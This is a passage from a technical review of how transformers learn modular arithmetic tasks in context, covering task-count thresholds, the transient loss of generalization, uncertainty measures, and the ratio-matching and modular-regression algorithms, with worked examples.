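Depth seems to have a different effect in the modular setting, where two layers did worse than four with 256 tasks. This may be because even the smallest regression network had four layers and could already carry out the general method. The regression result would then reflect a limit on what a network can store, and the modular result a limit on what it can compute.

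The thresholds also cover very different shares of the possible tasks. In the modular setting, 256 tasks are 30% of the total. Regression has infinitely many possible tasks, and Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold only roughly doubled each time they doubled the number of variables, from 8 to 16 to 32, although the space of possible tasks grows exponentially. Their networks therefore generalized from a much sparser sample.

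*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes and extends a theoretical result for regression by Lu and colleagues, in which the transition occurs when the number of training tasks equals the number of coefficients in a task. This rule cannot carry over to the modular setting. A modular task has two coefficients, so the rule implies that two training tasks would be enough, but the networks of He and colleagues needed over a hundred times as many. The regression theory starts from inputs that are already numbers, whereas the modular networks receive arbitrary tokens and have to learn multiplication and addition before they can generalize.

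The same broad pattern appears in many settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found in all its experiments, which include linear regression and a task about drawing balls from urns, that greater task variety moved transformers from memorizing towards generalizing. But a large number of tasks is not always enough. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* compares 480 regression networks that differ in the number of training tasks, from 4 to 2,048, and in the width of the spherical cap from which the task directions come. Even with 2,048 tasks, the networks could solve tasks on the far side of the sphere only when the cap's angle reached about 120 degrees, and adding layers did not change this. The modular map has no axis for the spread of tasks, because its second axis, α, varies the input pairs.

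## When during training does the ability to solve unseen tasks appear, and why can it disappear?

In a six-layer network trained on 256 tasks, accuracy on unseen tasks rises during training and then falls. He et al. observed this at a data fraction of 0.6, in curves averaged over three random seeds. Researchers call the loss of an in-context ability through further training *transience*. With 512 training tasks, the network could still solve unseen tasks when training ended after 200,000 steps, and with few tasks it never learned to.

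He et al. give two accounts of when the network memorizes and when it generalizes. In their introduction, the network learns its training tasks first and generalizes later. In their discussion of the run with 256 tasks, memorization is "initially suppressed" and prevails later, which puts the general solution first. Both can be true. The four-layer network that learned six tasks almost instantly may have memorized those, then found a general method, and memorized the other training tasks later. Accuracy on seen and unseen tasks should be about equal while a network relies on a general method, and should diverge once it relies on memorized tasks.

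### What early stopping hides

Early stopping hides such losses in the phase diagram, and it may also make weak networks look better than they are. He et al. checked unseen tasks every 1,000 steps on 16 random prompts. If the diagram uses these checks and counts only the last answer in each prompt, a network could pass the 75% cut-off by luck. A network that solves 65% of such prompts on average would get at least 12 of 16 right on 29% of checks, and would do so at least once in ten independent checks 97% of the time. Luck cannot explain the rise and fall of the ability, though, because the curves average three runs and a test of the final networks on 128 prompts showed that the ability had faded.

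Loss on the training tasks can keep falling while the ability to solve unseen tasks fades, so it is hard to choose when to stop training without testing on unseen tasks. A cleaner design would use one set of held-out tasks to choose the stopping point and another to report accuracy. He et al. do not describe such a split.

### Evidence for two competing solutions

He and colleagues attribute the fall in performance on unseen tasks to competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, two sets of connections in the same network that produce answers in different ways. Their main evidence is that, in the final six-layer network with 256 tasks, the loss on unseen tasks jumps after one example and then falls as more examples follow.

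To see why a jump followed by a fall suggests two solutions, suppose the network's prediction is a weighted average of lookup, with weight w, and a perfect general solver, with weight 1 − w. After one example of an unseen task, lookup assigns zero probability to the right answer for nearly all queries, and the general solver assigns it 1/29. The loss on those queries is therefore ln 29 + ln(1/(1 − w)). After several examples, the general solver assigns the right answer probability 1. If lookup still selects a wrong stored task, the loss falls to ln(1/(1 − w)).

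| Weight on lookup | Loss after one example | Loss after several examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.37 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.06 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 5.67 | 2.30 |
| 0.99 | 7.97 | 4.61 |

There is no jump without some weight on lookup, and no fall without some weight on the general solver. The last row also shows that a network's loss can be higher than the 3.37 it would get by guessing, even while a perfect general solver still contributes 1% of its prediction. A network may therefore lose its accuracy on unseen tasks before it loses the general method. If lookup puts all its weight on one wrong answer, accuracy collapses when w passes one half, however gradually w changes.

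The jump after one example was milder in shallower networks. With 256 tasks and a data fraction of 0.6, the final four-layer network showed a jump and then a marked drop, while the six-layer network relied heavily on memorization. He and colleagues attribute this to the deeper network's excess capacity. An appendix shows that four-layer networks can also lose the ability to solve unseen tasks, although they write in one caption that this does not happen at smaller depths. In the appendix, more training tasks or a larger data fraction prevented this loss.

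The effect of the data fraction is some evidence of what the networks store. If lookup stored tables of answers, raising the data fraction from 0.6 to 0.8 would enlarge them by a third, which would make memorization harder and help the general method persist. If it stored only the coefficients of each task, a larger data fraction would not make memorization harder. This evidence is weak, because more input pairs could also make the general method more accurate.

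These results show that two kinds of prediction influence one network's output, but they do not show where in the network either solution is. He and colleagues studied the internals of only two- and four-layer networks.

### Transience in image classification

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, described the effect in image classification. Each prompt gave a twelve-layer transformer eight labeled handwritten characters and a ninth to label. Three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the network could find the matching examples and copy their label. Each class kept its label throughout training, so the network could also memorize the labels and ignore the examples.

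Singh and colleagues measured copying by replacing the labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt. Accuracy on this test rose and then decayed, while the training loss kept falling. Chan and colleagues had seen a similar decay in accuracy in 2022, but some of their training prompts had no example from the query's class, so copying could not solve those prompts. In Singh and colleagues' data, copying was enough for every prompt. Chan and colleagues had also tried data of that kind, but they stopped at 500,000 steps, before the peak, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps.

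Singh and colleagues call transience the opposite of grokking, since the network moves from a more general solution to a less general one. They found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, removed transience over the training times they tested, although it returned when the penalty was too strong. The penalty helped when applied to the MLPs but not when applied only to the attention layers. They take this as evidence that memorized labels are stored in the MLPs and compete with the copying circuit.

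He and colleagues trained with strong weight decay, and their six-layer networks still lost the ability to solve unseen tasks. Regularization therefore does not always prevent the loss, though the two studies apply it differently, so its strength cannot be compared directly between them.

The two settings also differ in what disappears. In the image task, the network stops using the pairing of images and labels in the prompt. In modular arithmetic, the network still uses the examples after it shifts to lookup, because it needs them to pick a stored task. It loses only the ability to solve tasks it has not stored.

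### Why training can replace a general method with a stored one

In-context linear regression is a closer parallel. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) trained two-layer transformers on between 1 and 32,768 regression tasks, and on an unlimited supply. With intermediate numbers of tasks, the loss on new tasks fell and then rose again, as Panwar and colleagues had already noticed.

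Carroll and colleagues recorded every network's predictions on the same 512 prompts throughout training and found the two main directions in which they varied. The second direction corresponded to the difference between ridge regression, the general method, and the method that averages over stored tasks. The predictions of networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks curved towards ridge regression before approaching the stored-task method. The two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation.

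Their explanation is a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that shifts during training. Ridge regression is simple and does fairly well on the training tasks. The stored-task method is more complex, because it has to store the tasks, but it has a lower loss on them. Simplicity matters more early in training, and the difference in loss matters more later. Carroll and colleagues supported this by estimating the complexity of their trained networks.

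*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* turns the same idea into a formula. It models the network's prediction as a weighted average of a memorizing and a generalizing predictor. The weight on the memorizing one is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), where

η = γ N^(1−c) ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorizing predictor's average loss is on the training tasks. ΔK is how much more complex the memorizing predictor is, which the researchers estimated by compressing each predictor's program and stored data. They fitted γ, c and a third constant, which scales the complexities, to the transformers' outputs. The fitted model predicted the outputs closely throughout training in regression (R² of 0.97), and also did well in a classification task and the urn task.

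Since N starts small, ΔK dominates at first and the generalizing predictor gets most of the weight. As N grows, the first term overtakes it. The switch happens when η = 0, at

N* = (ΔK / (γ ΔL))^(1/(1−c))

None of the researchers' experiments used modular arithmetic, but we can calculate ΔL exactly for the modular tasks. A predictor's total loss over the 32 answers in a prompt is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the whole sequence of answers. Perfect lookup treats the n training tasks as equally likely, and 32 examples almost always single out one of them. It therefore assigns the correct sequence a probability of 1/n, so its total loss is ln n. A perfect general solver treats all 841 tasks as equally likely, so its total loss is ln 841, or 6.73. Lookup's advantage is the difference, ln(841/n).

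| Training tasks | Total loss per prompt, lookup | Advantage over the general solver |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4.16 | 2.58 |
| 128 | 4.85 | 1.88 |
| 256 | 5.55 | 1.19 |
| 512 | 6.24 | 0.50 |

With more tasks, memorizing has a smaller advantage (ΔL) and requires more complexity (ΔK). Going from 256 to 512 tasks cuts ΔL by a factor of 2.4. Since ΔK rises and the exponent 1/(1 − c) is at least 1, the formula predicts that the switch to memorizing comes at least 2.4 times later. If a network trained on 256 tasks lost the ability to solve unseen tasks around step 100,000, one trained on 512 would keep it until at least step 240,000, after the end of the run. The ability may therefore have lasted with 512 tasks only because training stopped too soon. Real networks carry out the general method imperfectly, so the true advantage of memorizing is larger than in the table, and the switch could come earlier.

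Researchers disagree about whether training on enough tasks makes the ability permanent. In the regression experiments of Raventós and colleagues, when the number of tasks was above a threshold, longer training moved the networks closer to ridge regression. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* reports the opposite in the urn task, where networks slowly drifted towards memorization even with many tasks. In its formula, however, the time until the ability disappears can approach infinity as the two predictors become nearly identical. Training the 512-task modular network four or five times as long would help test whether its ability lasts.

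In the same work, wider MLPs led to more memorization, which agrees with He and colleagues' view of the six-layer network. Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that wider networks kept the in-context ability for longer, which seems to conflict with this, but they widened the embedding, the list of numbers that all parts of the network read from and write to. A wider embedding may reduce interference between two solutions, while wider MLPs make it easier to store tasks.

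### Solutions that share parts

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* that a solution that eventually loses out can still emerge because it shares parts with the winning one. Competition alone does not explain why it emerges. "Coopetition" is a term from game theory for rivals that also cooperate. They trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on a shorter version of the image task, with two labelled examples before the query.

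A hybrid solution replaced copying. The network used a stored association between the query image and its label to find that label in the prompt, whichever image it stood next to. Singh and colleagues tested which solution the network relied on by swapping the labels of the two examples. A network that copies from the matching example gives the swapped label, while one that uses the hybrid gives the label from training. The network mostly copied early in training and mostly used the hybrid later.

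They then replaced the second layer at each point in training with the one from the end of the run. Apart from an initial phase, the network behaved as before, so the second layer must already have reached its final form while the network was still copying. The later change was in the first layer, whose heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to the current one.

In another experiment, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only copying could solve. These networks got stuck for a long time, but they learned to copy quickly when given the finished second layer from a network that had ended with the hybrid. Copying therefore emerged more easily when the hybrid was also available.

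A small mathematical model reproduces the pattern. It has two mechanisms, each of which works only when all three of its vectors are right. The mechanisms share two vectors, and a penalty discourages keeping both of the third vectors. One mechanism forms faster because its third vector is shorter, while the other reaches a lower final loss. In simulations, the faster mechanism appears first and the other then replaces it. When Singh and colleagues removed the difference in final loss, the faster mechanism persisted. In the real network, they made copying as good as the hybrid by using the identical image for the query and its matching example. Copying then persisted, including in a twelve-layer network.

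Singh and colleagues cite the modular result as another case of transience, but nobody seems to have run the layer-swapping test on modular networks. The test would be useful because lookup and the general method both need to multiply and add modulo 29 to turn examples into an answer, and they could plausibly share the parts that do this arithmetic. If so, the number of training tasks would mainly affect the parts that decide where the coefficients come from.

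### Does the transition show in the network's uncertainty?

In these experiments, researchers detect the general ability by testing the network on unseen tasks whose answers they know. Qchohi and Rossi asked whether they could detect it without answers, by measuring the network's uncertainty. They split this uncertainty into two parts. *Aleatoric* uncertainty would remain even if the weights were known exactly, for example because of noise in the data. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from not knowing which weights are right, and should shrink as the network learns.

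To separate them, they draw S versions of the network, with weights θ₁ to θ_S, from a distribution over plausible weights, and compute

EU(x) = H[(1/S) Σ p(y | x, θₛ)] − (1/S) Σ H[p(y | x, θₛ)]

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The first term is the total uncertainty of the averaged prediction. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual versions, which is the aleatoric part. Suppose two versions are each certain, but of different answers. Their average is split 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69, and each has an entropy of zero, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. If both versions gave 50–50 themselves, all of it would be aleatoric.

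The exact distribution over weights can't be computed for a network of this size, so Qchohi and Rossi used two approximations. IVON is a training method that learns a mean and a spread for every weight, using about as much compute as an ordinary optimizer. The last-layer Laplace approximation starts from a network already trained with AdamW. It estimates how sharply the loss curves around the final weights and uses this to set a spread for the last layer's weights only.

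The last layer of these networks has 29 × 512 = 14,848 weights, less than 0.1% of the total. Both methods also describe a single distribution of weights around one solution. They can measure how much the answers change when the weights shift slightly, but they would not represent uncertainty between two quite different algorithms.

### What the uncertainty measurements found

Qchohi and Rossi reproduced the threshold of 256 tasks and measured uncertainty on the same grid, which covers 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 tasks at six data fractions, with four seeds for each combination. The threshold appeared with both AdamW and IVON when the inputs were familiar. On unseen tasks with unseen inputs, the AdamW networks did well over a broader range of settings, while the IVON networks were competitive only at high data fractions.

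The AdamW networks with 256 tasks could still solve unseen tasks with familiar inputs after 100,000 training steps without early stopping. This is consistent with the ability fading later in training, but the weaker weight decay could also explain why it lasted. Qchohi and Rossi do not report the ability rising and then falling.

With few training tasks, most of the uncertainty was epistemic. Epistemic uncertainty dropped sharply at 256 and 512 tasks, while aleatoric uncertainty remained high. The data contain no noise and 31 examples practically always determine the answer, so the aleatoric uncertainty must come from the networks, whose individual predictions remain spread over several answers. The label "aleatoric" is therefore misleading here, since a better network could remove nearly all of this uncertainty.

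Qchohi and Rossi then varied the prompt for networks trained on 256 tasks with a data fraction of 0.8. As the number of examples increased from 1 to 32, aleatoric uncertainty fell to a floor, while epistemic uncertainty rose and then fell sharply under both approximations. They suggest the rise reflects the model's initial uncertainty about the task. A more specific reason follows from the formula. After one example the answer is usually undetermined, so all versions of a good network should spread their probability evenly and therefore agree. Once the answer is determined, the versions can disagree about it until further examples bring them into agreement.

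In a second test, Qchohi and Rossi gave each answer in a 32-example prompt some probability of being replaced by a random number, and raised that probability from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Accuracy fell smoothly and both kinds of uncertainty rose. Epistemic uncertainty rose more under Laplace than under IVON. They had expected wrong examples to raise mainly epistemic uncertainty, and they conclude that methods for separating the two kinds may not carry over to in-context learning. He and colleagues also corrupted answers, to learn which algorithm their networks use.

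### Before the transition or at it?

Qchohi and Rossi are inconsistent about when epistemic uncertainty collapses relative to grokking. In the abstract, they write that it collapses "when the model groks", and in the conclusion, that the collapse and grokking coincide. In the caption of their summary figure, the heading puts the collapse "at" the transition, but the next sentence puts it "before". In the discussion of the full transformer, they write that uncertainty peaks before accuracy crosses its threshold.

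The text best supports a peak before accuracy rises and a fall during the rise. It gives no delay in training steps, so one cannot tell how much warning the peak would provide. The evidence for timing is also narrower than the evidence from the grid, which compares finished networks with different numbers of tasks. The Laplace approximation was fitted only to final networks, so the curves over training presumably come from IVON.

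It is not known whether uncertainty could also be used to detect the loss of the ability. Networks with few training tasks, which probably relied on lookup, had high epistemic uncertainty, so it might rise again as a network comes to rely on lookup. But if every sampled version used the same wrong stored task, the epistemic uncertainty would be zero.

### What the linear model can explain

Qchohi and Rossi replace the transformer with Bayesian linear regression to explain why generalization and the uncertainty peak are both delayed. The model learns one vector of coefficients from m examples, and training gradually moves a Gaussian distribution over the coefficients towards the correct one. The ratio λ of coefficients to examples is below 1.

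The delay arises because the training inputs vary a lot in some directions and little in others. If the inputs have variance ν in some direction, the excess error in that direction shrinks like e^(−2at), with

a = (m/σ²) ν + 1/τ²

where t is training time, σ² the noise variance and τ² the variance that the model assumes for the coefficients in advance. Directions with small ν are slow to learn. They hardly affect the training error, which weights each direction by its ν, but they count fully in the error on new data. For large problems the smallest ν is (1 − √λ)². Late in training, the excess error on new data is therefore 1/(1 − √λ)² times the excess training error, which is 4 times for λ = 0.25 and about 380 times for λ = 0.9. Both shrink at the same rate, so the error on new data reaches any given level later, by approximately

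Δt = ln(1/(1 − √λ)) / ((m/σ²)(1 − √λ)² + 1/τ²)

For the uncertainty, Qchohi and Rossi count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a tolerance ε. They then take the entropy of the probability P of being correct,

h(P) = −P ln P − (1 − P) ln(1 − P)

which peaks at P = 1/2. This happens when the excess error is about 1.10 ε. They define the grokking time by 95% accuracy, which requires an excess error of ε/8. The peak on new data comes later than the peak on the training data by the same Δt as above, and they conclude that uncertainty and accuracy are two measures of one underlying process.

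In this model, the peak necessarily comes before grokking, because the peak occurs at 50% accuracy and grokking is defined as reaching 95%. With a 50% threshold, the two would coincide. The quantity that peaks also differs from the one measured in the transformer, because computing P requires the correct answer and the transformer measure does not. An appendix shows that the linear model's ordinary epistemic uncertainty has no such peak. It only rises, only falls or stays constant, depending on how wide the distribution is at the start.

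The linear model shows that a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing can occur without a change of algorithm, simply because some directions are learned slowly. This doesn't establish that the transformer's delay has the same cause, because the transformer has to learn a method for handling many tasks, while the linear model learns a single function and has no prompt. The linear model also has only one solution to converge to. In the regime that Qchohi and Rossi analyse, its error on new data falls steadily to a limit, so it doesn't reproduce the case where a network learns to solve unseen tasks and later loses the ability.

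## Which algorithms solve an unseen task from examples, and which do the models use?

A network has no stored solution for an unseen task, so it has to build its answers from the examples in the prompt. He et al. propose that their networks rescale earlier examples and add the results. Rescaling a single example is called *ratio matching*, and adding several rescaled examples is called *modular regression*. Both methods give the right answer without finding the hidden coefficients a and b.

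### Ratio matching

Suppose the query's input pair is a multiple of an earlier one, so that (x, y) = c(xᵢ, yᵢ) mod p for some number c. The answer is then the same multiple of the earlier answer,

z = c zᵢ mod p

because a(cxᵢ) + b(cyᵢ) = c(axᵢ + byᵢ). Take the task (6, 6) with p = 29 and the example (1, 2) → 18. The query (5, 10) is 5 × (1, 2), so the answer is 5 × 18 = 90, which is 3 modulo 29. The hidden coefficients give the same result, since 6 · 5 + 6 · 10 is also 90.

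To use this method, a network has to detect that one pair is a multiple of another and find the multiplier c. Two pairs are multiples of each other when x yᵢ − y xᵢ is zero modulo p, and c is then x times the inverse of xᵢ (or y times the inverse of yᵢ, if xᵢ is 0). Many multiples are hard to spot. For example, modulo 29, the pair (15, 1) is 15 × (1, 2), because 15 × 2 = 30 leaves remainder 1. Its answer is 15 times the answer for (1, 2), which is 18, so it equals 270, or 9 modulo 29.

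### Modular regression

When the query is not a multiple of any earlier pair, a network can still combine several of them. It needs numbers c₁, c₂ and so on, which act as weights, such that

c₁(x₁, y₁) + c₂(x₂, y₂) + … = (x, y) mod p

and the answer is then

z = c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ + … mod p

Suppose the prompt for the task (6, 6) contains (1, 2) → 18 and (3, 1) → 24. The query (4, 3) is (1, 2) + (3, 1), so the answer is 18 + 24 = 42, or 13 modulo 29. Most queries require scaling the examples before adding them. For example, (5, 4) is 13 × (1, 2) + 7 × (3, 1) modulo 29, so the answer is 13 · 18 + 7 · 24 = 402, or 25. We got the same answer earlier by using school algebra to find a and b first.

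With two examples, the weights are

c₁ = (x y₂ − y x₂) / D and c₂ = (x₁ y − y₁ x) / D, where D = x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

The method works for every query if D is nonzero, which is also the condition for finding a and b. Ratio matching is the special case in which only one weight is nonzero.

The weights depend on the input pairs and not on the answers, so they are the same for every task. This may be one reason it helped to give all the tasks in a batch the same input sequences. Hundreds of tasks in such a batch need the same weights at the same position, so their updates all push the network towards those weights. He and colleagues did not test this explanation.

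Ordinary least squares also predicts a weighted sum of earlier answers, with weights that depend only on the inputs. So does the single gradient step that von Oswald and colleagues found in their simplified attention layer. Modulo 29, however, a nearly correct weight, like a nearly correct coefficient, does not generally give a nearly correct answer. In the last example, changing c₂ from 7 to 8 would change the answer from 25 to 20.

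He et al. break the method into three skills: representing numbers in a way that makes modular arithmetic easy, multiplying, and adding. Ratio matching needs only the first two. They conclude that their two-layer and four-layer networks both learn these two skills perfectly, and that the four-layer network is better at adding.

### How many queries each method can answer

The 840 input pairs other than (0, 0) fall into 30 groups of 28, and within each group every pair is a multiple of every other modulo 29. The example (1, 2) → 18 therefore determines the answers for the 28 pairs in its group and for (0, 0), whose answer is always 0, so it covers 29 of the 841 possible queries.

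If all tasks are equally likely, no method can do better than guessing on the other 812 queries, because the 29 tasks that fit the example give 29 different answers to each. After one example, ratio matching is therefore the best possible method, and modular regression does the same thing.

With a second example from a different group, modular regression can answer all 841 queries, while ratio matching can answer only 28 more than before. After k random examples, the chance that at least one lies in the query's group is 1 − (1 − 28/841)ᵏ. The table shows the share of queries each method can answer. These figures are calculated for ideal versions of the methods, not measured on trained networks.

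| Examples in the prompt | Ratio matching | Modular regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 7% | 97% |
| 5 | 16% | practically 100% |
| 10 | 29% | practically 100% |
| 20 | 49% | practically 100% |
| 31 | 65% | practically 100% |

Ratio matching could answer every query only if the prompt had an example from each of the 30 groups, which would take about 120 random examples on average. With 31 examples, a perfect ratio matcher that guesses on the remaining queries would score about 66%. That is below the 75% cut-off in the phase diagram, so a network in the region of out-of-distribution generalization should be combining examples. The margin is small, though, and a ratio matcher could occasionally score above the cut-off by chance.

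The two methods differ most when given between two and ten examples, so accuracy on the early answers in a prompt is better evidence of which algorithm a model uses than accuracy on the last answer.

### Which queries the networks answer correctly

He and colleagues tested this on the unseen task (6, 6). They fixed the first k examples of a prompt, gave the network each of the 841 possible queries in turn, and plotted its right and wrong answers on a 29-by-29 grid. They plotted the queries that ratio matching can answer from the same examples next to each grid. Subtracting one grid from the other shows which queries the network got right although they are not multiples of any example, and which multiples it got wrong.

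After one example, the networks answered correctly only on multiples of that example. He and colleagues take this as a signature of their proposed algorithm, but lookup would produce it too. The stored task (0, 9) fits the example (1, 2) → 18, and for the query (5, 10) it gives 9 × 10 = 90, which reduces to 3, the correct answer. Any task that fits an example is right on all of that example's multiples, whether or not it is the true task, so the result after one example shows only that the network uses the example sensibly.

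The results with more examples are better evidence. The networks still solved multiples of earlier examples, but they also solved substantially more queries than ratio matching could. Neither lookup nor random guessing can explain the additional correct answers. A wrong stored task gives the right answer on only 29 queries, and random guesses would be right on about one in 29 of the remaining queries, or at most 28 on the whole grid.

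The number of extra correct answers grew with prompt length as the four-layer network moved from ratio matching to modular regression. The two-layer network did not fully make this change. It answered some queries by combining examples but struggled to do so in general, which He and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity. They suggest that it finds only some of the right weights.

The shift from ratio matching to modular regression may not be a switch between two separate mechanisms. Even a network that always used modular regression would look like a ratio matcher when given one example, because it would have nothing to combine. The shift is informative because it takes several examples, whereas a network that combined examples perfectly would complete it with two independent ones.

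A limited ability to add examples would produce a slow change of this kind. A network might be able to rescale any example, or add two examples and rescale the sum, but not give the two different weights. Each pair of examples would then work like an additional example. Such a network could answer about 10% of queries after two examples, roughly 40% after five and 85% after ten. It would resemble a ratio matcher at the start of a prompt and a modular regressor towards the end, while following the same rule throughout. The published description of the grids does not rule this out. Researchers could test it directly by grouping queries by the weights they require and checking whether models solve some groups earlier in the prompt than others.

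Some of the difference between the networks may also have nothing to do with depth. Both had 512 training tasks, but the two-layer network trained with a data fraction of 0.6, or about 500 of the 841 input pairs, and the four-layer network with 0.8, or about 670. The test grid covers all 841 pairs, so the four-layer network had trained on more of the tested inputs. It also trained with batches of 1,536 prompts instead of the usual 1,024, which gave it three prompts per task in each batch instead of two. Training both depths with the same data fraction and batch size would show how much of the gap is due to depth.

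### What happens when some of the examples are wrong

He and colleagues also tested the networks on prompts with some wrong answers. When they changed one answer, the four-layer network's accuracy was unaffected in longer prompts, wherever the wrong answer appeared, but the two-layer network was less robust. When they corrupted several answers at random positions, the two-layer network soon failed, while the four-layer network was highly robust in long prompts even with about 40% of the answers wrong. The pattern was the same when they changed the task but kept the input sequence.

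They take the network's resistance to a single error as a hint that it uses a weighted average of the examples. An ordinary average would dilute an error, but a weighted sum modulo 29 does not. Suppose the second example above reads (3, 1) → 25 instead of 24. It has weight 7 for the query (5, 4), so the answer changes from 25 to 32, which is 3 modulo 29. If a network summed all 31 examples with non-zero weights, one wrong answer would always make it fail, because the error times its weight cannot be a multiple of 29.

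The averaging must therefore be over several candidate answers. A network could, for instance, combine many pairs of examples and give the highest score to the answer that the most pairs support. Thirty-one examples form 465 pairs. If 12 of the 31 answers (about 40%) are wrong, 171 pairs contain two correct examples and agree on the right answer. The other 294 are spread over the 29 possible answers, about ten for each, so the right answer still has by far the most support.

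Voting would also explain why the resistance appears only in longer prompts. Two examples form only one pair. With three examples and one wrong answer, each of the three pairs usually gives a different task, and no method can tell which is right. With four or more examples, still with one wrong answer, the true task fits at least three of them, and any other task usually fits at most two.

Ratio matching protects much less against wrong answers in the examples, because 31 random examples contain on average only one in the query's group. If 40% of the answers are wrong, a ratio matcher would be right about 40% of the time. The four-layer network's resistance to wrong answers is thus further evidence that it combines examples, and the two-layer network's weakness is consistent with it relying mainly on ratio matching.

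It is unclear how well this carries over to other networks. The six-layer networks of Qchohi and Rossi lost accuracy smoothly as errors accumulated, but they were trained on 256 tasks rather than 512 and may have relied partly on lookup. An ideal solver would tolerate more errors than either group tested. With 60% of the answers wrong, the true task would still fit about 12 of the 31 examples, while the best of the 840 wrong tasks would typically fit about five.

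### Does the network ever work out a and b?

He and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a model that generalizes determines the task vector (a, b). When they introduce the setting, they write that such a model "must determine the underlying task vector" from the examples, and their discussion describes the general solution as one in which "the task vector is determined at inference time". But the algorithm they propose, and support with the grids, goes from the examples to the answer without computing a or b.

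A network can answer correctly without finding the coefficients. The single example (1, 2) → 18 determines the answer to the query (5, 10), even though 29 different tasks are still possible and the network cannot identify the true one. It might still keep track of all 29 candidates, which agree on this query, so correct answers after one example do not show how the network works.

With two independent examples, finding the coefficients and modular regression amount to the same calculation in a different order:

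c₁z₁ + c₂z₂ = [(z₁y₂ − z₂y₁)/D] x + [(x₁z₂ − x₂z₁)/D] y

On the left, the network compares the query with the examples to get the weights, then applies them to the earlier answers. On the right, the two expressions in square brackets are a and b, and the network needs the query only at the end. Both sides are always equal, so accuracy on correct prompts can't distinguish the two methods.

Any successful network also has the coefficients in the sense that an experimenter can get them from its answers, which are a for the query (1, 0) and b for (0, 1). It remains open whether the network computes them as an intermediate result before it sees the query, and then uses them to answer any query.

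One interpretation is that the networks learn rules that hold for every task, such as "if this pair is a multiple of an earlier one, scale the earlier answer", and apply them without first identifying the task. Several rules would apply to the same query, and their combined answer would improve as the prompt supplies more examples. The network would then behave as though it had identified the task, but only because its rules respond to the examples.

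The grids give this view some support. A network that settled on one task and applied it without mistakes would get every query in its grid right, or exactly 29 if it chose the wrong task. The two-layer network, using the same examples throughout its grid, got more than 29 queries right but not all of them, as we would expect if it assembled each answer separately. The evidence is not conclusive, because a network could also find the right coefficients and then make mistakes in multiplying and adding.

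The view is harder to defend or refute for the four-layer network. Modular regression is exact and works for every query, so "rules of thumb" describes it poorly. A network that applied it fully would have a general method for solving these problems, even if it never represented the task. The resistance to wrong answers doesn't settle the question, because a network could vote over either candidate answers or candidate tasks.

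### What evidence would decide

The most direct way to learn which algorithm a network uses is to look inside it. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines a "function vector" using patching, which means taking an internal vector that the network produces while reading one prompt and inserting it while the network reads a second prompt. If the network then answers a new query in the second prompt as the first prompt's examples would require, the vector represents the function.

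In the modular setting, the experimenter could use one prompt for the task (6, 6) and another for (2, 5), with the same input pairs in both. For the query (5, 4), the right answers are 25 and 1. If inserting a vector from the first prompt into the second changed the answer from 1 to 25, and changed the answers to nearly all other queries in the same way, the network would contain a representation of the task. The vector would have to come from a position before the query, because otherwise the experimenter might be copying an answer the network had already computed.

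If the network used modular regression without representing the task explicitly, no single vector of this kind should exist. The information would be spread over the examples, and changing the task would require replacing the answers in all of them. The theory in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* does not show which outcome to expect, because it analyses an architecture that compresses the whole prompt into one vector over several rounds of processing, and the query has access only to that vector. In the transformers of He and colleagues, the query can attend directly to every example.

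Researchers have extracted "task vectors" from language models. These are lists of internal activations that represent the task in a prompt, not coefficients like (a, b). *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that existing extraction methods often fail on regression tasks, in which the network has to infer a linear or non-linear function from numerical examples. These methods also require the researcher to choose the right layers separately for each model. Failing to find a task vector in one layer of a modular network would therefore not show that the network lacks one.

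*Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning* instead represents the task as a weighted sum of the outputs of all the attention heads, and learns the weights by gradient descent based on how they affect the model's answers. This could also work on the modular networks, which have only eight heads in the two-layer version and 16 in the four-layer version. An experimenter would have to learn the weights on some tasks and test the resulting vectors on others, because a method this flexible could succeed on the tasks used for fitting simply from being fitted to them.

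A simpler test, which needs only the network's answers, would be to give it a prompt whose examples include enough wrong answers to cause mistakes, then test it on all 841 queries. If the network selects one task before processing the query, its wrong answers should nearly all fit a single wrong pair (a, b). If it votes separately on each query, different mistakes should fit different pairs. He and colleagues use both the full grid of queries and corrupted prompts, but they do not report combining them.

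## How do attention heads and MLPs carry out the arithmetic?

Ratio matching and modular regression both require a network to multiply and divide modulo 29, but at the start of training its 29 tokens have no relation to one another. He et al. examined the internal vectors of trained two- and four-layer networks and found that many of them lie on circles. The numbers are ordered around these circles in a way that makes multiplication easy.

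### Multiplication as rotation

Modulo 29, the powers of 27 run through all 28 non-zero numbers before they repeat:

27, 4, 21, 16, 26, 6, 17, 24, 10, 9, 11, 7, 15, 28, 2, 25, 8, 13, 3, 23, 12, 5, 19, 20, 18, 22, 14, 1

The *discrete logarithm* of a number to base 27 is its position in this list. The number 2 comes fifteenth and 3 comes nineteenth, so log 2 = 15 and log 3 = 19. To multiply two numbers, we add their logarithms and subtract 28 if the sum is larger than 28, because the list repeats after 28 steps. For 2 × 3, the sum is 15 + 19 = 34, which becomes 6, and the sixth number in the list is 6.

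If we write the list around a circle, multiplying by 2 moves each number 15 places forward, and dividing by 2 moves it 15 places back. Zero has no logarithm, because no power of 27 leaves remainder 0. But it fits naturally at the centre of the circle, because rotation leaves the centre fixed, just as multiplying 0 by anything gives 0.
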